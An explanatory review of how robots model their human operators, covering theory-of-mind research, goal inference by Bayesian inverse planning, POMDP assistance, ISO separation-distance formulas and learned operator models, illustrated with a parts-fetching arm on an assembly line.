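# Theory of Mind in Robots: Modelling the Human Operator

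## What is a robot's model of its operator?

An operator model is whatever a robot stores or computes to predict or interpret the person it works with. It may be one line in a settings file or a large neural network. The operator is the person who directs, supervises, teleoperates (controls from a distance) or works alongside the robot. The deployer is the organisation or person who sets the robot up for a site and a task, and often decides what the model contains before the operator first works with the robot.

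For example, a robot arm on a wheeled base might bring parts to a factory worker who assembles cabinets. The worker is the operator, who directs the arm and can stop it at any moment with a button. The company that runs the line is the deployer. The next step needs either a bracket or a panel, and the worker decides which. Both parts are in bins along a rack, across a narrow aisle from the bench. The panel bin is a little to the worker's left. The bracket bin used to be beyond it, at the far left, but the night shift moved it to the far right. The worker may not know about the move. The worker may have ten years' experience in the job or may have started on Monday.

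### What the model can hold

The most obviously useful entry is the worker's goal, bracket or panel. Without an estimate of it, the arm has to wait for an order or fetch parts in a set sequence, and it brings the wrong one whenever the worker departs from the sequence. With an estimate, it can start fetching the next part while the worker's hands are still busy. Having the worker say which part is next is not a general solution, for two reasons given in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017). Many tasks have a continuum of goals, such as the exact spot on which to set an object down, and earlier studies suggest that people and robots collaborate badly when the person has to spell everything out.

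The model can also include the operator's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. If the worker thinks the bracket bin is still at the far left of the rack after it has been moved, the arm can show a notice before the worker walks to the wrong end. If the worker already knows about the move, the same notice is a nuisance. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) describes a robot Devin and Alami built in 2016 that estimated its partner's mental state during a shared plan and offered information only when the partner needed it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with the same kind of mismatch between assistive robots and their users. When the two disagree, the robot may be the one that is wrong, for example because its map is out of date.

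A capability model, which is separate from a model of the operator's beliefs, estimates which tasks the operator can do and how reliably. When helping a new recruit with assembly, a robot arm might bring parts one at a time, in the order of the instruction sheet, and hold each panel steady during fastening. For a veteran, it might leave the parts within reach and keep out of the way. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) draw on a psychological account in which team members each model the others' beliefs and capabilities, which lets them work together fluently without constant talk. Their own robot models only its teammate's beliefs, as the two move through a household.

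A worker's workload changes faster than their skill, from minute to minute rather than over weeks. A robot arm that estimates workload could hold back a routine question while the worker is lining up a hinge, and ask it once the hinge is in place.

Finally, the worker has expectations of the arm. Someone who expects it to stop short of the bench may hit the button when it rolls closer, though nothing is wrong. If the arm could estimate that expectation, it could slow down early or signal its approach. Such an estimate is a second-order model, the robot's model of what the operator thinks about the robot. Operators can also expect more than the robot can do. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Factors* that a human-like body and motion lead people to credit a robot with intent and social competence that it may lack. An arm on wheels probably encourages this less than a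 humanoid does, but a worker who has received the right part ten times in a row could still easily conclude that the arm "understands" the job.

One observation can be evidence about several of these entries at once. A worker who stands still for five seconds may be undecided, inexperienced, counting screws, or waiting for the robot arm, whose camera records much the same image in each case.

### Theory of mind, from chimpanzees to robots

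Psychologists use the term theory of mind for explaining and predicting behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees do this. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because those who attribute them can use them to predict what others will do.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the cage or sat behind a box. The trainer then gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which cement blocks weighed down the box.

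It was less clear what this showed about Sarah. She might have been completing a familiar sequence by association, since she had climbed and reached for things in her own cage. She might have attributed to the actor the purpose of getting the bananas, and picked what she would have done herself. Or she might have attributed both the purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it. Premack and Woodruff favoured the third explanation but conceded that the experiment could not decide between them. Robot designers face a similar choice. They can train a program on sequences of behaviour, or give it a representation of the operator's goals, or of both goals and beliefs. In familiar situations, all three approaches may lead a robot arm to help in the same way.

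To tell them apart, one needs a case in which belief and fact differ. Wimmer and Perner devised one for children in 1983, the false-belief task, which Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) describe in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard, and while he is out playing, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who answers "in the cupboard" is predicting from Maxi's belief, while one who answers "in the drawer" is predicting from where the chocolate really is.

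Some psychologists had objected that the task was needlessly hard and that three-year-olds would pass a simpler version. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that, across countries and many variants of the task, children go from below chance to above it during the preschool years. The youngest children score below chance because they tend to name the place where the chocolate really is, rather than guessing. An arm makes the same error if its software predicts the worker's path from the true positions of the bins.

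*Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (Scassellati, 2002) brought this line of psychology into robotics, and the field generally regards it as the first systematic attempt to do so, according to *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026). Work on robot dialogue, teamwork and gaze followed, and in 2018 the journal *Science Robotics* listed theory of mind among the field's grand challenges. An editorial, *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* (Gurney, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), notes that research has concentrated on first-order models, which cover what a person thinks but not what that person thinks others think. It adds that current AI systems mostly reason about mental states only when instructed to.

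Jung quotes a broad definition of theory of mind by Penn and Povinelli. It covers any system, "whether theory-like or not", that predicts or explains behaviour by postulating unobservable inner states that cause it. A program that stores a probability for "the worker wants a bracket" and uses it to predict what the worker will do would qualify, regardless of whether machines can understand anything.

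Jung argues that robotics relies too heavily on this idea. In Jung's view, people do not usually decode one another's hidden states. A raised hand, for example, becomes a greeting partly through the other person's response. Jung thinks a robot would do better to learn how to keep an exchange going and repair it when it breaks down. Jung cites language models and the 2016 work of Sadigh and colleagues on autonomous cars as evidence that coordination is possible without inferring mental states. The cars are a doubtful example, because Javdani and colleagues describe Sadigh's work of that year as predicting how other drivers will respond and inferring their internal state. Jung's objection has limited force in parts delivery, because the worker wants a bracket before the arm moves, and the robot can be right or wrong about that. It has more force at the handover, where the worker and the arm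 have to settle together who moves first and where the part changes hands.

### From a fixed rule to nested beliefs

Operator models differ in how much structure the designer builds in. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares three levels of structure in human-robot interaction (HRI). At the first level, the robot has no separate model of the person and learns by trial and error which of its own actions work. At the second, it learns to predict the person's actions, and at the third, it models the person as someone who pursues a reward. Models with still more structure include the person's beliefs, including beliefs about the robot. The differences are clearest in a single example, such as a worker who wants a bracket, has not heard that the bin has moved, puts down the screwdriver and walks left.

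If the arm follows a fixed rule, such as "after each finished step, fetch the next part on the list", the walk does not affect what the arm does. It fetches the right part as long as the worker keeps to the list. An advantage of such a rule is that the deployer can read and check it.

A black-box predictor is a model trained to predict a person's next actions without assuming goals or beliefs behind them. Swamy and colleagues tested one version, a neural network that predicts the person's next movements from the recent movements and current positions of the person and the robot, along with the robot's plan. Suppose the deployer trained such a network on last month's recordings, when workers who set off to the left mostly ended up at the far-left bin. It will predict that this worker is heading there too, and it will be correct because the worker is acting on last month's layout. Once the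 whole shift has learned of the move, the network's predictions will be wrong until somebody retrains it.

A noisily rational model assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably they pick the better one. For each possible goal, the arm's software computes how well a walk to the left would serve it, then shifts probability towards the goals that the walk serves well. This method can handle detours and small mistakes. But if the software uses the true positions of the bins, a walk to the left leads towards the panels and away from the brackets, so the arm fetches a panel.

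If the model includes beliefs, the arm also estimates where the worker thinks the bins are. If the worker was off shift during the move and has not looked to the right since, walking left is about equally consistent with wanting either part. The arm's estimate of which part the worker wants therefore stays uncertain until the worker passes the panel bin, and then it favours the bracket. The arm can then fetch the bracket and tell the worker about the move.

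A second-order model is useful when the worker stays at the bench and holds out a hand. A goal-seeking model has little to score here, since the worker is not heading anywhere. But if the arm has an estimate of what the worker expects of it, the outstretched hand suggests that the worker believes a part is already on its way. This nesting can continue indefinitely ("I think about you thinking about me thinking about you"), so designers limit it. Some stop after one or two levels. Swamy and colleagues avoid the regress by giving their simulated human access to the robot's future plan, which they admit is a very strong assumption. Javdani and colleagues instead assume that the user acts without considering the robot's help. People also struggle with deep nesting. Premack and Woodruff, who left it out of their study, put the comfortable human limit at about four steps.

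A richer model has more quantities to estimate, often from the same few seconds of video. In *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) list what an artificial agent needs at a minimum: a way to infer others' beliefs from observation, a way to turn those beliefs into predictions, and a way to handle nested beliefs. Yet in PsychSim, their simulation platform, an agent's models of others are usually simpler than its model of itself. The designers drop variables that hardly affect the agent's own reward, and make up for the lost precision by predicting that others will probably, not certainly, take the best action. Driving simulations by Swamy and colleagues showed that assuming a reasoning human does not always give better predictions than a black-box model.

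### Planning when the goal is hidden

An estimate of the worker's goal is only useful if the arm can act on it while it is still uncertain. The standard tool is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the method with a robot lost in an office building, where its wheels slip and many corridors look alike. The robot therefore keeps a probability for every place it might be. It might be almost certain, for example, that the robot is in the north-east corner of the fourth or seventh floor, with a small chance of the fifth. After each move and each new observation, the robot updates these probabilities and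 picks the action with the best expected result across all the places. Planning researchers call the set of probabilities the robot's "belief", which is different from the operator's belief state.

The same method can estimate the operator's goal instead of the robot's location. The arm can see the bench, the bins and the worker, but not whether the worker's goal is the bracket or the panel. It infers this from the worker's movements.

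Suppose, for illustration, that fetching the right part saves the worker 20 seconds, fetching the wrong part wastes 30, and asking a question takes 5 and always gets a true answer. If the two parts are equally likely, fetching either one loses 5 seconds on average (half of 20 minus half of 30), while asking first gains 15. Fetching without asking becomes the better choice only when the arm's probability for one part rises above 0.9. The robot doesn't need a separate rule for when to ask. As Kaelbling and colleagues stress, a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both.

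A third option is to drive up to the rack, which helps whichever part the worker wants and gives the robot more time to observe the worker. Javdani and colleagues built their system around actions of this kind. In one experiment, people used a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork towards one of several bites of food. The usual method, which they call predict-then-act, gives no help until it can predict a single goal with enough confidence. With several bites on the plate, this took 29.4 seconds on average, and the method assisted for only 31% of the time. The POMDP version turned the fork the right way and moved towards all the bites from the start. Users finished faster and with less joystick input. They preferred it for feeding but showed no measurable preference for it in an easier grasping task.

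To run fast enough, the system computes each action as if it will know the operator's goal for certain at the next step. It therefore never acts just to learn the goal, and would never ask the five-second question. This does little harm with a joystick, since every push of the stick gives new evidence of the goal. The method suits the fetching arm less well, because a worker bent over a cabinet may give no such evidence for minutes.

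The method also needs a lot of information in advance. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists what earlier work of this type assumes is known: the set of possible goals, how the user acts under each goal, and how the world responds to actions. The software can never assign any probability to a goal missing from the set. If the worker is walking over to get a tape measure, the arm's software can only divide its probability between the bracket and the panel.

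The information in a robot's model of its operator can come from several sources. The deployer can enter some of it before work starts, such as the parts list and the map of the bins. The operator's observed behaviour is evidence of goals and habits, and performance records (error logs, completion times) help the robot estimate skill and workload. A language model pretrained on large amounts of text can provide general expectations about how people assemble cabinets, though it has no data on this particular worker. A robot can combine several of these sources. For instance, the deployer's parts list can define the possible goals, and the robot can use the worker's movements to update the probability of each.

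## What can the deployer build into the model before work starts?

Before work starts, the deployer of the parts-delivery arm can give it a model of the worker as well as a parts list and a map of the bins. The simplest model treats the worker as a body that might walk into the arm. Richer ones give the worker a role in a shared plan, simulate the worker's reasoning, or use the robot's own way of making decisions as a stand-in for the worker's. Most of these models are useful before the arm has observed anything, but somebody has to write them, often without having met the worker.

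### A body walking towards the robot

Industrial safety rules contain a very thin model of the operator, with no goals, beliefs or skills. It is a person who may walk straight at the robot at any moment, at a fixed speed, and the robot has to be able to stop before they meet. Engineers call the method speed and separation monitoring. The edition now in force, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a binding annex on the separation distance. The method comes from an older technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 edition absorbed, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the formula from that specification:

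S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels while reacting, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

To calculate S_h, the deployer multiplies the person's assumed speed by the robot's total time to react and stop. A related standard, ISO 13855, fixes the speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). If the arm needs 0.5 seconds to react and stop, a walking worker covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over the remaining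 0.4, it travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. With 0.1 metres for C and 0.05 for each measurement error, the total is 1.3 metres, which is a lot in a narrow aisle.

The distance the robot needs depends heavily on the person's assumed speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 metres per second because of the size of its workspace, and arrived at about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, the same robot would need about 0.53 metres.

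*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone. The robot runs at full speed while both zones are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone, and stops only when the person enters the inner one.

This model works equally well for a veteran, a new recruit or a visitor, whether or not the arm has guessed the right part. An inspector can check it with a tape measure and a stopwatch. However, the formula assumes walking speed, so somebody who runs will cover more ground than it allows for. Hartmann and colleagues also note that the part of the standard that covers the robot itself excludes applications on mobile platforms, so the deployer of an arm on wheels would need to consult other rules too.

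Cautious assumptions about the person can also reduce how much work the robot does. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated 15,000 seconds of a robot arm moving objects near a person, using recorded human movements. A standard controller, which used a fixed approach speed of 1.6 metres per second for the person, ran at an average of 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps, about one every six minutes. A second controller, which used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm, completed 994. Unlike the standard controller, it could also swerve off its path, so the better model of the person may account for only part of the gain. Swerving is a hazard near shelves and benches. A third controller, which limited how far the arm could stray, reduced the average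 deviation from the path by 63% compared with the second.

### Roles, plans and permissions

To decide which part to fetch or who should fasten the hinge, a robot needs more than a safety distance. The deployer can describe the job as a plan with steps for both partners. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (Devin, Milliez and colleagues, 2016) describes how Rachid Alami's group in Toulouse does this. The group's Human-Aware Task Planner takes a goal and works out a sequence of actions for both the person and the robot. It applies social rules, such as sharing the effort, and considers which tasks each person knows how to do.

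Someone at the company has to choose how the planner uses that knowledge. If the aim is to train the person, the planner favours plans that give them tasks they have not done before. If speed matters more, it gives them as few unfamiliar tasks as possible. For example, the first setting would assign the hinges to a recruit who has never hung a cabinet door, and the second would avoid this where it could. The robot explains a task only to people who do not already know it.

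The deployer can also put permissions into the same plan, such as that only the worker may drill, or that the arm may fetch parts without being asked but may not take one out of the worker's hand.

A shared plan also makes the worker more predictable, since the arm can expect them to carry out their steps. In the Toulouse system, the robot estimates whether each person is aware of the current plan, and it looks for a new one when somebody's unexpected action makes the old one unworkable. A supervisor can read the plan before the shift and see who is supposed to do what, which is harder with a neural network.

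The main difficulty is writing a model of a person by hand. *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Unhelkar, 2020) argues that this takes a long time and usually leaves gaps, because the developer has to foresee every situation. Unhelkar experienced this while working with BMW on CobotSAM, a robot arm on a rail that brings parts from a depot to workers on an assembly line. The developers specified the map, the parts, the delivery order and the robot's own motion, along with a model that predicted where people were going. A team took two years to build the whole system. Devin and colleagues write that robots are still far from fluid joint action with people.

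### Simulating the worker's reasoning

The arm can use a plan to detect that the worker has departed from it, but not to explain why. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011) look for the reason with cognitive models, programs that simulate how a person thinks, for instance by recalling a fact and then choosing an action. When a teammate does something unexpected, their robot runs several hypothetical versions of the teammate's model. Some versions have different knowledge or beliefs, and others make a different choice with the same knowledge. The robot then picks the version that best explains what the teammate did.

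Suppose the worker walks left as before, but the plan now calls for a bracket. A simulated worker who knows the bin has moved and follows the plan would walk right, so the arm can rule out that explanation. A simulated worker would walk left if they had missed the announcement, or if they knew about the move but had decided to do the panels first. The arm needs more evidence to choose between these two explanations, such as whether the worker was on shift when the bin moved. The choice matters because a worker who missed the announcement needs to be told about the bin, while one who is doing the panels first needs a panel.

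In the experiment by Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, people judged a robot with this ability to be a more natural and more intelligent teammate than two alternatives. One alternative said nothing about the unexpected action, and the other only pointed out that it differed from what the robot had expected. This is evidence about how people see the robot, not about whether its explanations were usually right or whether it would help a team finish sooner.

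This approach lets the arm state its explanation in a form the worker can dispute, such as "you may not have heard that the brackets moved". But as with a fixed set of goals, the robot can only choose among explanations that a developer has made possible.

### The robot's own decisions as a template

A developer can reuse the robot's own decision-making software as a model of the person. This resembles simulation theory in psychology, which holds that people understand others by running their own mental processes from the other person's position. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) applied the idea to Leonardo, a humanoid robot, in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*.

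Leonardo's software first converts its sensor data to the person's viewpoint and removes whatever the person cannot see. It feeds the rest into a second copy of the program that maintains the robot's own beliefs. It matches the person's movement to one that Leonardo can make itself, such as reaching for a lock. It then works upwards through Leonardo's task descriptions, each of which links a precondition, an action and a result, until it finds the goal that the movement probably serves. Finally, it switches back to the robot's own beliefs to decide how to help.

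In one test, a person watched somebody put cookies in box A and chips in box B, then left the room. The experimenter swapped the contents. When the person came back and tried to open box A, Leonardo had to infer that they wanted cookies, although the box now held chips. It then used a remote control to open another box that held cookies. Leonardo chose correctly in this test and all the others, including one with two partners who had seen different things. Twenty human volunteers did the same tasks by handing over a snack, and 13 to 16 of them chose correctly, depending on the task.

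The robot had an advantage in this comparison because ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the objects and on the partners' headbands and gloves, while some volunteers had trouble remembering where everything was. Leonardo's software also followed only one explanation of the person's behaviour at a time. Breazeal and colleagues note that more complex settings would require several, each with its own probability.

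Breazeal and colleagues also tested whether the template helps a robot learn from a teacher. A teacher filled the holes of several blocks with pegs but skipped a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher's view. A learner could conclude either "fill every hole" or "fill every hole except the blue one". Leonardo's simulated counterpart preferred "fill every hole" when it considered the teacher's viewpoint, and the other rule when it did not. In every task and condition, its choice matched the most popular one among human learners. But a template can match the most popular choice and still be wrong about most people. In this task, only 6 of the 20 people who watched a live teacher followed the "fill every hole" rule, while 13 followed various other rules.

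*MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022) deals with this problem by learning how each person differs from the robot. Its assistant warns a driver about other cars in fog, either by highlighting them on a display or by speaking. The software first learns to drive by itself through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). During this training, the developers randomly hide some sensor readings so that it also learns to cope with partial information, as people have to.

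The developers then copy the trained model and insert small adjustable parts called implants. A perceptual implant removes what the driver probably cannot see, such as cars beyond a certain distance. A policy implant shifts the choice of actions, for example towards steering a little further left. The software adjusts only the implants to make the driver's recorded actions as probable as possible. The rest of what the model has learned about driving stays fixed, so little data is needed from each person.

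To decide what to tell the driver, the assistant runs both models together. Its own model predicts the traffic, and the adjusted copy predicts what the driver will see, believe and do. It then looks for the messages that maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^t × (r_t − C_t)

Here r_t is the reward for good driving at step t, C_t is the penalty for communicating, and γ can give later steps less weight. The assistant therefore stays silent about a car that would not affect the driver's decisions.

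Chen and colleagues first tested MIRROR on simulated people built from recordings of ten real ones. They compared it with behavioural cloning, a black-box predictor that learns to copy a person's actions. The cloned models predicted actions in new recordings best, yet they led to worse advice. MIRROR produced good models from only four recorded runs. In a search-and-rescue game, another imitation method finished a step or two sooner than MIRROR, but it did so by revealing nearly the whole map.

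In the main study, 21 people drove in a realistic simulator in thick fog. Each drove six rounds without help, which provided the training data, and then six rounds with each of three assistants. They had fewer collisions with MIRROR than with the assistant that used cloning or with no help at all. The third assistant also used implants, but was designed to align the driver's beliefs with its own rather than to improve the driving. It communicated more than five times as much as MIRROR, without a significant benefit to the driving. Fourteen people were most comfortable with MIRROR, and the other seven preferred the third assistant. A few found MIRROR too quiet to trust fully.

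Everyone drove the unassisted rounds first, so practice may explain some of the improvement over driving without help. Practice is less likely to explain the advantage over cloning, because Chen and colleagues varied the order of the assistants.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the template would be useless if the person differed greatly from the robot. This could be a problem on the assembly line. A robot arm can hold a panel at full stretch for an hour, so its way of lifting is a poor guide to how a worker with a sore shoulder will do it. More data of the same kind also may not reveal why a person acted as they did. A driver who fails to brake may not have seen the car ahead, or may have seen it and not been worried. Either explanation could fit the same recording, but only a driver who hasn't seen the car needs a warning.

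### Combining the developer's knowledge with data

A developer often knows a lot about a job but can't write a full model of the person doing it. On the cabinet line, for example, everyone might know that a panel's brackets go on before the panel, but not how long each step takes or which route people choose. Unhelkar's thesis offers a way to use such partial knowledge.

It begins with what Unhelkar calls an Agent Markov Model. This describes a person with a few quantities, some observable and some hidden. For the cabinet worker, s could be the worker's position, which the arm can see, and x the worker's goal, which it cannot. The model then needs three sets of probabilities:

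- π(a | s, x), the probability of each action a, given the position and the goal
- T_x(x′ | x, s, a), the probability that the goal changes to x′
- T_s(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next position, given the current one and the action

The developer supplies the last of these, because it mostly concerns how people move. The software has to learn the first two. It estimates π directly from behaviour and does not assume, as a noisily rational model does, that the worker tends to pick the better action, so it can also represent habits that serve no purpose.

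Many combinations of goals and habits can explain the same walk across a factory floor, so recordings alone often lead to the wrong model. Unhelkar addresses this with constrained variational inference. Ordinary variational inference approximates an unknown probability distribution by searching a simpler family of distributions for the closest match. The constrained version searches only distributions that agree with what the developer has said. The developer can fix a probability, set its minimum or maximum, or fix the ratio between two probabilities. For example, the developer can set two probabilities equal by specifying that after the brackets, the worker is equally likely to start on the left or the right panel. Adding this constraint doesn't require redesigning the statistics.

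Unhelkar tested the method on people making sandwiches in a mock kitchen, a task with the same structure as assembly work. They fetched ingredients, added a sauce at one of two stations, and wrapped the sandwich at one of two others. The software had to infer which of these five places a person was heading for. One way to train it is to have somebody go through the recordings and label the person's goal at each moment.

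With a simulated sandwich maker, the error on new recordings was 31% of moments without labels or statements about the job. About 800 labels reduced it to 1%, and adding some twenty statements reduced it to 0.2%, the same error as with about 3,200 labels and no statements. The statements therefore added little here, but they matter more when labels are unavailable. In a simpler simulation, an agent walked back and forth along five squares, and the software did not know its goals. A statement about where the agent never changed goals cut the error from 53% to 30%, and adding the approximate times of goal changes cut it to 14%.

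On recordings of real people, the error was 2.7% with full labelling, 4.5% with the combined method, and 34% when learning without help. These figures come from only three test recordings. Unhelkar did not report results for partial labels without statements on this data, so it is unclear how much the statements helped with real people.

The method also makes some mistakes permanent. If a developer sets the probability of an action to zero, no number of observations can raise it, because the search never considers any other value. If a worker found a good way to fit the panel first, the arm could not learn to expect it while the developer's statement remained in place. A maximum of 5% would be safer, but the estimate could never go higher, even for someone who works that way every day.

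### Who can correct a wrong entry?

Staff turnover is a common reason for a supplied model to be wrong. Suppose the previous worker at a bench was a beginner, the deployer stored that rating under the bench's name, and a veteran has now taken over. The arm explains the hinges every morning to somebody who has fitted thousands of them. If a beginner had replaced a veteran instead, the arm would have left out an explanation the new worker needed.

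The veteran's options depend on which part of the model is wrong. In Devin and colleagues' architecture, the user can refuse a plan or ask to do or not do particular tasks, and the planner then tries to accommodate this in a new plan. That would get the veteran the right tasks for the day, but it might not change the skill record behind the plan, and Devin and colleagues describe no way for users to edit that record. Performance records could eventually correct the rating, but the robot would keep giving explanations in the meantime.

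Corrections to safety settings have to come from the deployer or whoever else is responsible for the robot cell. A worker should not be able to shorten the stopping distance because the arm seems slow, and ISO's standard requires safety settings to be verified. Data from the site can still inform these corrections. The system in *Data-Driven Configuration* tracks where people stand over time, proposes new zones, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. But it combines everyone's positions, so it corrects the model of the workforce, not of one unusual worker.

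Models that learn from an individual can adapt to that person, who may still have little direct say in them. Chen and colleagues fitted the implants to how people drove, not to what the drivers said they had seen. Unhelkar suggests asking the person for their goals or having them label a recording of their own work. Either method lets the worker contradict the model, unless the developer has already ruled out their answer. When the deployer describes the operator in a language model's prompt, the same question arises of whether the operator can correct the description.

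The assembly worker can always halt the arm with the stop button, but the wrong entry will still be in the model when the arm starts again.

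## How can a robot infer the operator's goal from what the operator does?

The deployer can tell the arm that the worker will next want a bracket or a panel, but usually not which one. The worker's movements are better evidence of that. The robot can use a model of how somebody with a known goal would act to infer which goal best explains the worker's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand one another. Robots that help people steer an arm or share a workbench use much the same mathematics.

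### From steps to probabilities

The calculation starts with a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the worker has moved. The software then needs a likelihood, which is how probable the worker's action would be under each goal. The noisily rational model supplies it:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the software divides by the total over all available actions to make the probabilities add up to 1. An action has a high value if it leaves the person close to the goal or with little effort left to reach it. Even a bad action has a probability above zero. If the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person picks at random. If β is very large, they almost always pick the best action.

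Bayes' rule combines the two parts:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the worker knows where both bins are, and the arm starts with the bracket and the panel equally likely. The worker can step right, towards the brackets, or left, towards the panels. A step to the right is worth 1 unit more than a step to the left if the goal is a bracket, and 1 unit less if it is a panel. With β = 1, a worker who wants a bracket steps right with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.73. One who wants a panel does so with probability 0.27. After one step to the right, the probability of the bracket is

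(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further step multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the probability rises to 0.88 after two steps and 0.95 after three. With β = 3, each step multiplies the odds by about 20, so the probability reaches 0.95 after one step.

In the earlier example with the five-second question, fetching without asking became the better choice when the probability exceeded 0.9. The arm's estimate would exceed that probability on the worker's third step if β were 1, and on the first if β were 3. The higher value saves time, unless the worker was only stepping aside for a colleague.

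The prior can come from the deployer's plan. If brackets come next four times out of five, the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the bracket. With β = 1, the bracket is still the more likely goal after one step towards the panels, with probability 0.60. A second step lowers that probability to 0.35.

The arm can also use the probabilities of the goals to predict where the worker will go. It works out the probability of the next step under each goal, weights it by the probability of that goal, and adds the results. After one step to the right with β = 1, the probability of a second step to the right is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.61. The arm can use this prediction to keep out of the worker's way, even if it never fetches anything based on its guess about the goal.

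### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues tested the model against human judgement. Sixteen people watched animations of an "alien", drawn as a dot, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was.

Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien walked around the wall although the gap led straight to goal B, people concluded that it was probably not going to B. They still thought so when its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. The model makes the same inference, because the detour has a low value for somebody heading to B. Without the gap, the same path would not be evidence against B.

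A model in which the animated alien had one fixed goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.82. A version in which the alien could change its goal along the way reached 0.97, but a simple rule that used only the latest movement reached 0.96. All the models gave similar results for most of the animations, and the simple rule failed mainly where the earlier path mattered.

Allowing for a change of mind can greatly alter the arm's estimate of the worker's goal. Suppose the worker takes three steps towards the brackets, then turns round and takes two towards the panels. With a fixed goal and β = 1, the probability that the worker wants a bracket is still 0.73, because the steps towards the brackets outnumber those towards the panels by one. If the software instead assumes a one-in-four chance after each step that the worker chooses afresh between the two parts, the probability falls to 0.33.

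The fixed-goal version also fit people's ratings best with a β of 0.5, while the version with changing goals fit best with a β of 2. With a fixed goal, only carelessness could explain a change of direction, so the alien had to be modelled as more careless, which means a lower β. β therefore describes the person only in part, because it also makes up for whatever the designer has left out of the model.

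In a third experiment, 23 people saw the alien take one or more routes to its final goal and then predicted its route from a new starting point. When it kept passing through the same out-of-the-way spot, they expected it to do so again. A model with intermediate goals correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for a model with changing goals and −0.03 for one with a single fixed goal. A robot arm faces the same inference problem when a worker always goes to the bins by way of the tool board.

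These correlations show that the model's inferences resemble people's guesses, but not that it would infer a worker's goal correctly. The participants knew that the alien was pursuing a goal, and they could see the whole maze. The model also assumes that the person being observed knows the true layout, which a worker may not.

### From goals to preferences

Much of what a worker wants concerns how the work is done, rather than a particular place or object. One worker might prefer to have all the parts on the bench before starting, while another wants them one at a time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers such preferences by looking for a reward that would explain the worker's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward.

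The designer first lists the features of a situation that might matter, such as the worker's waiting time, the clutter on the bench and how close the arm comes. The software assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s) = w₁ × φ₁(s) + w₂ × φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures one feature of the situation s, and each w is a weight the software has to learn. A large negative weight on clutter would describe someone who will accept a delay to keep the bench clear.

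*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) uses a method by Abbeel and Ng to find the weights. The software adds up how much of each feature occurs in people's demonstrations, counting later steps for less. It then does the same for a random way of doing the task and uses the gap between the two totals to choose new weights. For example, if people kept their benches much clearer, a clear bench gets a higher weight. The software works out the best behaviour under the new weights, compares the totals again, and repeats this until some mixture of the behaviours it has tried comes close to the demonstrations. It cannot learn that a worker dislikes noise if the designer never listed noise as a feature.

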